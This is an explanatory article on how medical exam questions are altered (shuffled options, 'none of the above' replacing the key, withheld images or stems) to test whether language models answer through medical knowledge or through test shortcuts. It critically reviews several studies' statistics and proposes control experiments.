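# Altered medical exam questions as tests of whether AI models take shortcuts

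## How is a medical exam question altered, and what is a shortcut?

Medical schools and licensing boards test physicians with multiple-choice questions, and AI researchers use the same questions to measure how much medicine a large language model has learned. (A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of text; many current ones also accept images.) The best models now match or beat physicians on several of these question sets, but it is less clear what their scores mean, because a model can reach the right answer through medical knowledge, a question memorized from its training data, or some feature of the test unrelated to medicine. Researchers try to tell these routes apart by deliberately changing a question, which is called a perturbation, and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should.

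### The single-best-answer question

Most of the questions are single-best-answer questions. According to the item-writing guide of the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021), such a question begins with a stem, which usually describes a patient and then asks something about the case. A list of options follows, made up of the one answer that earns the mark, called the key, and three to seven others, called distractors.

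Because the question asks for the "best" answer, the examinee ranks the options against one another and does not have to prove that the key is true or the rest false. One of the guide's examples describes a 32-year-old man whose face and limbs have grown weaker over four days, soon after a respiratory infection. The key is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves. The distractors include polio and myasthenia gravis, which experts would call somewhat likely, but less likely than the key. Some perturbations disrupt this ranking.

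NBME also gives writers a "cover-the-options" rule, under which a good examinee should usually be able to answer from the stem alone. The guide's example of a question that fails is "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" Its options cover heredity, pain, sex and treatment, so nobody could guess from the stem which fact the writer had in mind. Removing the options makes such a question unanswerable, so a wrong answer isn't evidence against the model.

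### The question sets

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected MedQA from real and mock licensing exams publicly available online. The US part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set, and most questions describe a patient at some length. To stay within fair-use law, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four. The common version of MedQA is therefore already an altered exam. A five-option version also circulates. The chance level (the accuracy of random guessing) is 25% with four options and 20% with five.

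*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 four-option questions from mock tests and from the entrance exams that medical graduates in India take for postgraduate training. It excludes questions that depend on an image or a table. The questions average about 13 words, and many test a single fact. The top candidates in the real exams average about 90%.

The harder cases come from two medical journals. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) took 1,524 cases from the Clinical Challenge feature of *JAMA* for *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*. Each has a long case description, four options and a question such as "What is your diagnosis?" or "What would you do next?". The originals include images, which Chen and colleagues left out to test text-only models. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) runs an Image Challenge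 with five options per case. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) retrieved all 948 cases published from 2005 to 2023 for *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*. Some of these cases include a full clinical history, but others have only an image and the words "What is the diagnosis?", so removing the image leaves almost nothing.

Scores on all four sets are now high. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026. The two best on MedQA, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. The same two models scored 83.8% on MedMCQA, below the 90% that strong candidates reach. On the image cases, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) recorded scores of 80.9% on NEJM and 86.6% on JAMA for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *The Illusion of Readiness*. In Buckley and colleagues' data, human respondents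 chose the correct answer on the NEJM cases 49% of the time.

### One question in its altered forms

The following question is invented.

> A 45-year-old woman has been short of breath since this morning and has pain on the right side of her chest. The picture shows her chest X-ray. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Heart failure
> B. Pleural effusion
> C. Pneumonia
> D. Pneumothorax
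> E. Pulmonary embolism

The X-ray shows the edge of a partly collapsed right lung, with nothing but air between it and the chest wall. That is a pneumothorax, so the key is D. (A pleural effusion is fluid in the same space, and a pulmonary embolism is a clot in an artery of the lung.)

| Alteration | What the examinee now gets | What a competent examinee should do |
|---|---|---|
| Options shuffled | The same five options, with pneumothorax at A | Keep the answer and give its new letter |
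| Key replaced by "none of the other answers" (NOTA replacement) | Option D no longer names a disease | Change the answer to "none of the other answers" |
| Distractors replaced | Pneumothorax beside gout, glaucoma, migraine and appendicitis | Keep the answer |
| Options withheld (open-ended format) | The stem and the X-ray | Keep the answer and write it out |
| Stem withheld | The five options, with no case and no X-ray | Say that information is missing |
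| Irrelevant detail added | "She is a bookkeeper and moved house last spring" | Keep the answer |
| Image withheld | The stem and the options | Say that information is missing |
| Image swapped | The same text, with an X-ray of pneumonia | Change the answer to pneumonia |

NOTA replacement changes the kind of question as well as its answer. *Writing Assessment Questions*, a guide for teachers from Washington University in St. Louis, warns that a "none of the above" option turns a best-answer question into a true-false one, because the examinee must weigh each option against every diagnosis that the list leaves out. This is easy when the X-ray is decisive, but in a vaguer case an examinee could reasonably choose pulmonary embolism as the best of the listed diseases and lose the mark. The guide adds that correctly choosing "none of the above" does not show that the learner knew the answer.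 Someone might reject the other four diseases without recognising a pneumothorax.

Replacing distractors can make a question easier or harder. Gout and glaucoma make the invented question trivial, whereas a giant bulla (a large air pocket inside the lung that can look similar on an X-ray) would make it harder for anyone. Gu and colleagues took their replacements from other questions in the same set, and in one variant they replaced a single distractor with the word "Unknown".

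In the open-ended format, someone has to decide whether "collapsed lung" counts as "pneumothorax". Researchers often leave this to a second language model, called an LLM judge, whose mistakes then affect the score. Any detail meant to be irrelevant must also have no bearing on the diagnosis, such as a house move. A long flight last week would not qualify because it raises the odds of a clot. An examinee who read about the flight would be right to give pulmonary embolism more thought, even though the diagnosis should still rest on the X-ray.

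Gu and colleagues hold that a model without the image should decline to answer, or choose "Unknown" if that is an option. But their prompt told the models to reply only with the letter and text of an option. A human candidate given that instruction, with no penalty for guessing, would guess too. Accuracy at chance level is therefore no sign of anything wrong, but accuracy well above chance needs explaining.

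### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that leads to the right answer on a test without the knowledge or perception the question is meant to measure. Suppose pneumothorax is the correct answer more often than the other four diseases across many published questions. A model that has learned this pattern could pick D without seeing the X-ray or being able to recognize a collapsed lung. It would answer correctly on the test but fail in a clinic, where the pattern does not hold.

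Gu and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from the words "productive cough" and "fever", which often occur near "pneumonia" in its training data, rather than from the X-ray. The example is weaker than it looks, because cough and fever are evidence of pneumonia and a physician would use them too. Relying on them is a shortcut if the question was meant to test X-ray reading, but not if it was meant to test diagnosis from any available information.

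The second case is called legitimate inference. Buckley and colleagues describe an NEJM case about a rash under ultraviolet light. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, answered "erythrasma" without the picture. Its stated reason was that ultraviolet light specifically identifies this skin disease. The model correctly applied medical knowledge to a fact in the stem. The invented question would allow the same kind of inference if its stem included a sudden onset, no breath sounds on the right and a hollow note when the doctor taps the chest. A correct answer without the X-ray would then show that the question was flawed as a test of image reading, not that the model had bypassed the medical reasoning.

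Contamination is a separate problem, in which the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. It can produce the same results as a shortcut, and not all of the alterations detect it. Shuffling the options exposes a model that has memorised "the answer is D", but not one that has memorised "pneumothorax" for this particular woman, which would also answer correctly without the X-ray. Nananukul and Kejriwal test for memorisation by showing the model only the options and asking it to write the question. They call this a proxy, because distinctive options reveal a lot about the question. For example, anyone shown the five diseases above could guess that the patient is short of breath.

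New exams offer a more direct check. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Japanese licensing exams of 2019 and 2025. The Japanese health ministry released the 2025 questions and answers only after the models' stated training cut-off dates. The models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% over both years, and none did significantly worse on the 2025 exam. Memory of the exact questions cannot explain the 2025 scores, though memory of similar ones might help a little, since exams tend to repeat similar questions every so often, as Pal and colleagues note about their own material.

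Altering a question can also make it harder. If a researcher replaces the wrong options with more plausible ones and accuracy falls, the model may have relied on the old ones being easy to rule out, or the new question may simply be harder, and the drop alone doesn't show which. Physicians and students also lose marks on harder questions, and they score higher when they can see the options, an effect that test researchers call cueing. The fairest comparison is therefore between the model's drop and that of people given the same change.

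### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy in percentage points. A fall from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms.

Accuracies with different chance levels need a correction before anyone compares them. Let A be the accuracy and c the chance level, and suppose that an examinee knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Then A = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

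(A − c) / (1 − c)

A model that guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer will score 80% if it knows 73% of the answers on a four-option exam, or 75% on a five-option exam. Without options, a guess is almost never right, so the score on the four-option exam would fall from 80% to about 73%, even if the model used no shortcut and the questions became no harder.

The weak point is the assumption of even guessing, because examinees who do not know an answer can often rule out some of the options. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 74.2% on the five-option MedQA and 78.6% on the four-option version. Better odds on blind guesses alone would have raised its score only to about 75.8%. The rest of the gain probably comes from questions where GPT-4 had narrowed the choice to two options and the deletion removed the wrong one.

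A model that declines to answer a question earns no mark for it, so refusals can push its accuracy below c and its corrected accuracy below zero. Gu and colleagues apply the formula with c = 20% to NEJM questions without their images and set negative values to zero. A model that correctly declines to answer because the X-ray is missing then gets the same value as one that picks at random.

A paired comparison can test whether a drop in accuracy is larger than chance would produce, since the model answers the same questions before and after the change. Suppose it gets 160 of 200 right before and 146 after, a drop of 7 percentage points. Only the questions whose result switched provide evidence about the effect of the change. If the alteration had no effect, a switch from right to wrong would be as likely as one from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives the probability, under that assumption,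 of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If x questions switch from right to wrong and y switch the other way, the usual statistic is (x − y)² / (x + y), which statisticians compare with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. When few questions switch, they calculate the probability directly, treating each switch as a fair coin toss.

If the model lost 14 questions and gained none, the result is as unlikely as 14 coin tosses all landing on the same side, which happens about once in 8,000 tries. If it lost 44 and gained 30, the drop is again 7 points, but luck alone would produce a split that uneven roughly one time in ten. A model with the second result may still be more worrying, because more than a third of its results switched. Some of them might have switched even if the questions had not been altered. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4V often switched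 between two options when they gave it the same case again. Running the unaltered questions twice shows how often results switch without any alteration.

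## What happens when the correct option becomes "none of the other answers"?

Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" (NOTA) removes the one option that a well-prepared examinee would look for. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a short study published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025, found that six models all scored lower after this change, and one lost nearly half of its correct answers. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues made the replacement in 100 questions from MedQA, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of these questions, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually resolves on its own, so the original answer was "Reassurance". Without that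 option, the examinee has to rule out each of the other answers to conclude that NOTA is correct.

Each model answered both versions and was instructed to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini are reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other four were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

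| Model | Original questions | With NOTA as the key | Drop in percentage points | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% (63 of 68) | 83.82% (57) | 8.82 | 2.70 to 18.92 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% (65) | 79.41% (54) | 16.18 | 10.81 to 29.73 |
| "Model 3" | 88.24% (60) | 61.76% (42) | 26.47 | 17.57 to 39.19 |
| "Model 4" | 92.65% (63) | 58.82% (40) | 33.82 | 24.32 to 47.30 |
| "Model 5" | 85.29% (58) | 48.53% (33) | 36.76 | 28.38 to 51.35 |
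| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% (55) | 42.65% (29) | 38.24 | 27.03 to 51.35 |

### Do the statistics hold up?

Three rows have numbers instead of names because the article's text and table don't match. The methods section lists Claude as model 3, Gemini as model 4 and GPT-4o as model 5. The text, however, gives the 18-question drop to GPT-4o, the 23-question drop to Claude and the 25-question drop to Gemini. Bedi and colleagues sorted the table by size of drop and may have renumbered the rows, in which case the text is right. GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NOTA questions in two other experiments described below, which supports the text.

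The article also calls the drops "relative", though they are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, Llama lost 47% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-R1 lost just under 10%. The article also describes the net losses as the number of questions that "were incorrect", and some readers took this literally. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, a press summary, reported that DeepSeek got six questions wrong and Llama 26. On the altered questions, DeepSeek actually got 11 wrong and Llama 39.

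Each of the 68 questions is worth 1.47 percentage points, so the ends of the confidence intervals should normally be multiples of that. But all twelve printed endpoints are multiples of 1/74, such as 2.70% (2/74) and 18.92% (14/74). Perhaps Bedi and colleagues calculated the intervals on an earlier set of 74 questions and did not update them. The intervals also sit a little high, with the midpoint of o3-mini's at 20.27, four points above its reported drop. Bedi and colleagues attribute the intervals to bootstrapping (resampling the questions at random many times) in the methods section, but to McNemar's test in the note under the table.

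Bedi and colleagues report that even the two reasoning models declined significantly. For DeepSeek-R1, that depends on a number they do not print. Its net loss of six questions could mean six losses and no gains, or seven losses and one gain, and so on up to eleven losses and five gains, because it had five wrong answers at the start that it could have put right. By McNemar's exact test, six losses and no gains give

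p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

and seven losses with one gain give

p = 2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 0.07

which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If DeepSeek-R1 got even one question right only in its altered form, the exact test no longer finds a significant decline. The chi-squared approximation is more lenient. Without a correction for small numbers it gives 0.03 for the seven-to-one split and 0.06 for eight to two, and the article does not specify which form of the test Bedi and colleagues used.

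The other five results remain statistically significant however the gains and losses were split. o3-mini originally got only three questions wrong, so its least favourable split is 14 losses and 3 gains, which still gives p = 0.01. For the remaining four models, every possible split gives p < 0.01. The doubts about the intervals and row labels therefore don't change the main finding that most of these models did much worse on the altered questions.

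### From a lower score to "pattern matching"

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions describe the same patient and require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should keep its score. If the score falls, the model was probably matching patterns. Bedi told Dolan that it was like a student who does very well on practice tests but fails when the questions are reworded. The article concludes that a system whose score drops from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinics, where doctors often see unfamiliar presentations, and that AI should for now stay in supporting roles under human supervision.

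Conclusions about unfamiliar patients go beyond the experiment, because the altered questions kept the same patients and changed only the list of answers. A closer clinical parallel would be a doctor asking a model to choose among three drugs when none of them suits the patient. A model that picks one anyway could do harm, and NOTA questions are relevant to that risk.

Bedi and colleagues cite an earlier paper that used the same replacement and much the same argument. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) reasoned that the new correct option is unrelated to the question in wording or concept, so a model cannot reach it through a memorised association. They applied the change to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to 950 from UNED-Access 2024, a private Spanish set of university-entrance questions. Sixteen models had to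 answer with only a letter.

On the English MMLU questions, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, GPT-4o from 84% to 58% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 72% to 60%. The average relative drop was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the difference between those two averages as a sign of contamination, since models are more likely to have seen the public questions in training. But the private exam result is more telling, because nobody had published its questions and the models still lost half their marks. Memorization of particular questions therefore cannot be the main cause. The paper's other argument for contamination does not match its numbers. The abstract reports larger drops for questions in their original language than for translations, but the average relative drop was slightly larger in translation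 on both MMLU (58.4% against 56.9%) and the Spanish exam (50.2% against 49.8%).

### Rejecting every option is a different task

The Washington University guide warns that a "none of the above" option makes test-takers judge each option true or false instead of ranking them. A model that has memorised no questions could therefore be very good at ranking diseases but poor at rejecting them all.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence of this gap in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (MCQA means multiple-choice question answering). For each model, they kept only the MedMCQA and MMLU questions that it answered correctly in every order of the options, so lucky guesses or a preference for one letter were unlikely to explain its success. Each model therefore started with a score of 100% on its own set of questions. When "None of the above" replaced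 the correct answer, GPT-4o scored 60.1% on its MedMCQA questions, GPT-4o-mini 42.6% and LLaMA 3 70B 24.9%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues then turned every option into a separate true-or-false question. GPT-4o accepted 88.7% of the correct MedMCQA options and rejected 80.2% of the wrong ones. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 92.3% of the correct options but rejected only 42.3% of the wrong ones. LLaMA thus accepted most of the wrong options when it saw them alone, although it had never chosen them when the correct answer was also listed. The phrase "least incorrect" in the paper's title refers to this pattern.

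For some models, these rejection rates come close to predicting the NOTA scores. A MedMCQA question has three distractors, and a model that judges them separately has to reject all three before it chooses "None of the above". If GPT-4o's mistakes are independent, its chance of rejecting all three is 0.802³, or 52%. The same calculation gives 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 34% for GPT-3.5, against measured scores of 42.6% and 36.0%. All three models scored above their calculated values, as they would if mistakes clustered in the same questions, which would raise the real scores somewhat. The calculation fails for LLaMA 3 70B, where it gives 8% against a measured 25%, so that model must have been doing something other than judging the options one by one.

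Two further experiments in the same paper are weaker. In one, Wang, Zhao and colleagues took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced its chosen option with a meaningless token. The model then picked the correct answer to 31% to 49% of the MedMCQA questions, but a blind guess among the three remaining real options would succeed 33% of the time. In the other, open models were on average 84% to 99% as confident in the most tempting wrong option as in the right one. Those averages include only wrong options that the model had already accepted as true, which makes a close match likely.

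The results by subject in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' paper fit the distinction between ranking and rejecting. o3-mini's accuracy fell from 97% to about 93% in college mathematics and from 87% to 66% in anatomy. These figures are converted from the paper's chance-corrected scores. Someone who has calculated that the answer is 12 can see at once that 12 is missing from the list, without refuting the other numbers. Anatomy questions seldom allow such a calculation, so the examinee has to recall the right structure unprompted or find a reason to reject each one listed.

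### Working out the answer first

If models go wrong because they compare the options before working out an answer, then making them solve the problem first should help. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) offers a test of this. It used 100 questions on the physics of radiation treatment, 17 of which require a calculation. A medical physicist on the research team had written the questions in the style of the American board exam. Because the team had already published them, the models' training data could have included them. The researchers therefore shuffled the options five times and gave all five versions to each of five models.

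All five models averaged above 80% on the shuffled exams, with GPT-4o at 90% and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at 94%. GPT-3.5 had scored about 54% on these questions in late 2022. The models were also compared with the majority vote of nine people (four board-certified medical physicists, three residents and two research fellows). o1-preview scored higher than the majority vote on the whole exam, and GPT-4o scored higher on the calculations.

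The researchers then replaced the correct option with "None of the above" in every question of all five versions. Every model did much worse. The article shows most of the new scores only as bars in a chart, but o1-preview and GPT-4o still scored higher than the others, especially on the calculations.

Changing the prompt recovered part of the loss. When Wang, Holmes and colleagues told the models to explain their reasoning, solve the problem step by step and only then give a letter, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 24% to 68% on the calculation questions, a gain of seven or eight of the 17 questions per exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B also improved, while o1-preview and GPT-4o changed by only about one percentage point. Gemini had the knowledge for many of the questions it had been failing, so its first NOTA score was a poor measure of what it knew about radiation physics. The score did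 measure whether the model solves the problem before it turns to the options.

However, written reasoning only partly solves the problem. Bedi and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompts throughout, and four of their six models still lost more than 25 percentage points in accuracy. Reasoning steps may have helped less there because most MedQA questions require no calculation.

### Models that avoid "none of the above", and one that overuses it

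In Sánchez Salido and colleagues' paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9% of the altered MMLU questions right and Gemma 7B got 7%. Ignorance alone doesn't explain these scores, because random guessing would get 25%. These models either accepted a distractor as correct nearly every time or avoided the "none of the other answers" option.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that a model might learn to avoid "none of the others" because exam writers often include it as an option, but it tends not to be the correct one. A model trained on many exams would pick up that pattern, as would an experienced student. The researchers count this avoidance as reliance on memory. It is a shortcut on ordinary exams, but the model has remembered a habit of exam writers, and it could still know plenty of medicine.

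Wang, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that avoidance of "None of the above" explains some of the drop in accuracy, but not all of it. When they began the prompt with worked examples in which "None of the above" was correct, GPT-4o rose from 60.1% to 67.5% on the MedMCQA questions and GPT-4o-mini from 42.6% to 51.4%. In a separate test, they replaced the correct answer with a meaningless token, offered no "None of the above" option, and told the model that it could respond "no answer". GPT-4o did so on 60.0% of the MedMCQA questions, about the same as its score before the worked examples, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 32.6%, well below its earlier score. Both should have improved if the words "None of the above" had been the obstacle. Models may be reluctant to leave an exam question unanswered in any form, but a failure to reject the wrong options would produce the same numbers.

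Choosing NOTA too readily is just as much of a problem. In every experiment so far, NOTA was the correct choice in all of the altered questions, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100% without reading about the patient. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. MediPhi, a medical model, was the only one to gain from the alterations, by 3.8 percentage points on the Polish-language exams, though it lost 30 points on the English versions. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to the NOTA questions and concluded that MediPhi had overfitted to the option "None of the answers is correct".

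Their study is also the one that includes models from 2026. The best of these, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. But these figures average NOTA replacement with two other alterations, in which the model has to name every correct statement or every correct option and gets no credit for a partly right set. Guessing almost never works on these questions, and people would find them harder too. NOTA replacement alone could have lowered Qwen3.5's score by much less than 28 points, or by more.

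Lasik and colleagues also checked whether exposure to the questions in training could explain the losses. They used a quiz method that estimates how many of an exam's questions were in a model's training data. The estimates were 3% to 16% for MedGemma-27B and 14% to 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. Yet MedGemma's scores fell slightly more on the altered questions, by 44 to 52 points compared with 43 to 48 for Llama. The quiz covered only the two graduation exams and measured exposure to the questions, not to their answers. Even so, the comparison suggests, as the results from the private Spanish exam do, that memorised questions played a minor role.

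The Polish study left out commercial flagships such as Claude and GPT-5 because of their cost. The commercial models in the other experiments date from early 2025 or earlier. Their drops in accuracy may be a poor guide to how the systems that now score about 95% on MedQA would do, particularly since Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that newer models tended to lose less.

### When a remaining option is defensible

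NOTA replacement also fails when a distractor is worse than the key but not wrong. For example, an invented question might ask for the most appropriate treatment for a young man with a streptococcal throat infection and no allergies. The key is penicillin, and one distractor is azithromycin, an antibiotic that doctors usually keep for patients who cannot take penicillin. If NOTA replaces penicillin, azithromycin becomes the best treatment listed, but it is debatable whether it is correct. An examinee who chooses it has understood the case and followed the usual exam rule of picking the best option, but loses the mark because the key is now NOTA.

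In Bedi and colleagues' study, a clinician checked the altered questions for such cases, and only 68 of the 100 passed. The article does not explain each exclusion, but the stated test was whether NOTA had become the correct answer, so for about a third of a random sample of MedQA questions it apparently had not, or not clearly enough. The other experiments replaced the answers automatically. Sánchez Salido and colleagues, for instance, used a script to filter out questions with options such as "all of the above", and assumed the remaining distractors were wrong by design. If anything like a third of medical questions fail a clinician's check, tests altered automatically will count many reasonable answers as errors, and part of the measured drop will come from this marking.

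This objection can explain only some of Bedi and colleagues' results. They relied on one clinician and report no second opinion, so a few of the 68 questions are probably still doubtful. A few would be enough to account for DeepSeek-R1's six lost marks, but not for Llama's result. DeepSeek-R1 missed 11 of the altered questions and Llama missed 39, so at least 28 of Llama's errors came on questions where DeepSeek-R1 chose NOTA. It is hard to argue that all 28 of those questions had a good answer among the distractors.

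### Telling the explanations apart

A drop after NOTA replacement could thus have several causes, and the basic experiment cannot separate them. The most useful addition would be questions in which NOTA replaces a distractor and the correct answer stays on the list. Let H be the share of questions on which a model chooses NOTA when it is correct, and F the share on which it chooses NOTA when it is wrong. A model that always picks NOTA has H = F = 100%, so H − F is zero. Suppose two models both reach H = 60%, which would give them the same score in the experiments described above. If F is 2% for the first and 40% for the second, the first can tell the two kinds of question apart fairly well, while the second mostly tends to choose NOTA whether or not it is correct.

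This control exposes a model like MediPhi, but a model with a low H and a low F may be either avoiding NOTA or failing to reject the distractors. True-or-false questions about each distractor, like those of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, can distinguish these causes, and clinicians who judge the same statements can show which distractors are defensible. Another control would reword the key without changing its meaning, for example from "Reassurance" to "Explain that no treatment is needed". A model that had relied on familiar wording should score lower, even though the right answer is still an option.

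| Possible cause of the drop | A distractor becomes NOTA, the key stays | Each distractor as a true-or-false question | The key in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the key's familiar wording | Little change | No clear prediction | Accuracy falls |
| The model ranks the options but cannot reject them all | Little change | It accepts options that clinicians reject | Little change |
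| The model avoids NOTA | Little change | It rejects the distractors | Little change |
| A distractor is defensible | Little change | It accepts options that clinicians accept too | Little change |

An exam that mixed both kinds of NOTA question would also remove an obstacle to testing people. Wang, Holmes and colleagues did not give their altered exams to physicists, because a person would soon notice that the answer was always "None of the above". This pattern was not visible to the models, which received each question separately. If NOTA were correct only about as often as any other option, physicians and models could take the same exam, and their drops in accuracy would be directly comparable.

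Bedi and colleagues could learn more about the errors without a new exam by reading the reasoning their models wrote out. If a model wrote that the newborn's foot would straighten without treatment and then chose a plaster cast, its medical reasoning was correct and it failed when choosing an option. If it never mentioned that the condition resolves by itself, it had probably relied heavily on the word "Reassurance" in the original list to find the answer.

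## Do the order and the quality of the wrong options matter?

Unlike NOTA replacement, shuffling the options keeps the correct answer on the list, so the question should be equally hard. In most recent experiments, shuffling has barely changed the average scores of strong models, although some of their individual answers change. More tempting distractors lower models' scores by about ten percentage points, but they also make the question harder.

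### How order can affect an answer

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), a study that used teaching exams, distinguishes two kinds of bias. A model may favour a letter, for example because "A" is a common English word, or a place in the list, such as the last option, which it has read most recently. A model may also have memorised that the published answer to a particular question is "D".

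Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked 26 small open models from late 2023 whether various statements were true. Half of the models answered "A" almost every time, and 11 of those 13 still did when the researchers randomised which answer was labelled "A". In a 2023 study of 20 models, described in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Zheng and colleagues had already found that models prefer certain letters regardless of content. These results are now mainly of historical interest because today's models are much stronger.

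### Why the average can stay flat

Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers on a four-option exam and picks A on all the other questions. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it gets a quarter of those other questions right by luck and scores 85%. After the options are shuffled, the correct answers are still spread evenly, so it scores 85% again. But on three-quarters of the questions it doesn't know, A is now a different option, so the model has changed 15% of all its answers while its score has stayed the same.

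As in McNemar's test, let x be the losses and y the gains. If w is the number of questions where one wrong answer replaces another, and N the total:

change in accuracy = (y − x) / N

share of answers changed = (x + y + w) / N

In the example, x and y are equal and cancel out. Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, so researchers should also report how often a model keeps the same answer.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, measured how reordering the options affected both accuracy and individual answers on 15 medical datasets. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Among the eleven models listed in the main text, mostly the more accurate ones, reordering moved average accuracy by at most 1.4 points but changed between 4.5% and 16.6% of the answers. The medical model Baichuan-M3-235B changed the largest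 share of its answers, though its accuracy rose slightly.

Du and colleagues also replaced the letters A to D with the numbers 1 to 4 without changing the order of the options. This changed fewer answers than reordering did for each of the eleven models, so a preference for particular letters probably doesn't fully explain the effect of reordering.

Models sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), models answered the same 1,273 questions three times. Jev, a service that scores the listed options directly instead of writing text, chose the same option all three times on 98.1% of them. In Du and colleagues' tests, reordering the options changed more than 6% of Jev's answers. The datasets differ, but random variation probably explains only part of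 that change. The least consistent model repeated its answer on only 92.3% of the unaltered questions, so a 6% change after reordering would mean little for that model.

Consistency has limits as a measure too. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) found that several measures of consistency depend on which orders of the options researchers try, and a question with four options has 24 possible orders. A model can also be consistently wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared small models on clinical questions with varied wording, and the most consistent model, Gemma 2, was the least accurate.

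Researchers can see position bias in a model's average score if they put the correct answer in the same position in every question. The imaginary model above would score 100% with every correct answer at A and 80% with every correct answer at B. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on MMLU in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. When the models had to answer immediately, the gap between their scores at the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B, 12.1 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

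The instruction "Let's think step by step" cut the gap to 5.1 points for the smallest Qwen model and 2.7 for the largest, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias and that models trained to reason at length have almost none. The evidence on size is mixed, since Qwen3-8B had a smaller gap than Qwen3-235B when both answered immediately. The gap also varied by language, and GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

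### Shuffled medical questions in 2026

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) adapted tests that Gu and colleagues had used mostly on image questions. Afrasyab, a physician who funded the work through his own company, gave 100 MedQA questions to four models that reason before answering. The table shows the models' accuracy with the answer options in each order, then how often they chose one of the remaining wrong answers in two further tests described below.

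| Model | Correct, original order | Correct, shuffled | Wrong option chosen, key deleted | Option chosen, case removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 92% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 95% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 6% | 15% |

McNemar's test found no significant effect of shuffling for any model, but with 100 questions, this is weak evidence that shuffling has no effect. If shuffling changed five of a model's answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, its accuracy would fall by five percentage points, but the exact test would still give p = 0.06.

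Afrasyab therefore also checked for equivalence, meaning whether the data rule out an effect larger than five percentage points in either direction. For Opus, Grok and Gemini, the 90% confidence interval for the change lay within that margin, so any average effect on these three models is probably smaller than five points. A bias of two or three points is still possible. Afrasyab added the check after collecting the data, so the margin was not fixed in advance.

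GPT-5.5 failed the equivalence check because it improved too much. It gained four correct answers and lost none, and the 95% interval for its gain is one to eight points. That interval excludes zero, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.125. The two disagree because the interval comes from resampling the same 100 questions, and no resample can contain a loss when the original data had none. Chance remains a reasonable explanation for the four gains. When Afrasyab repeated the test with 300 questions, GPT-5.5 gained only 0.7 points, and no other model's score changed by more than that.

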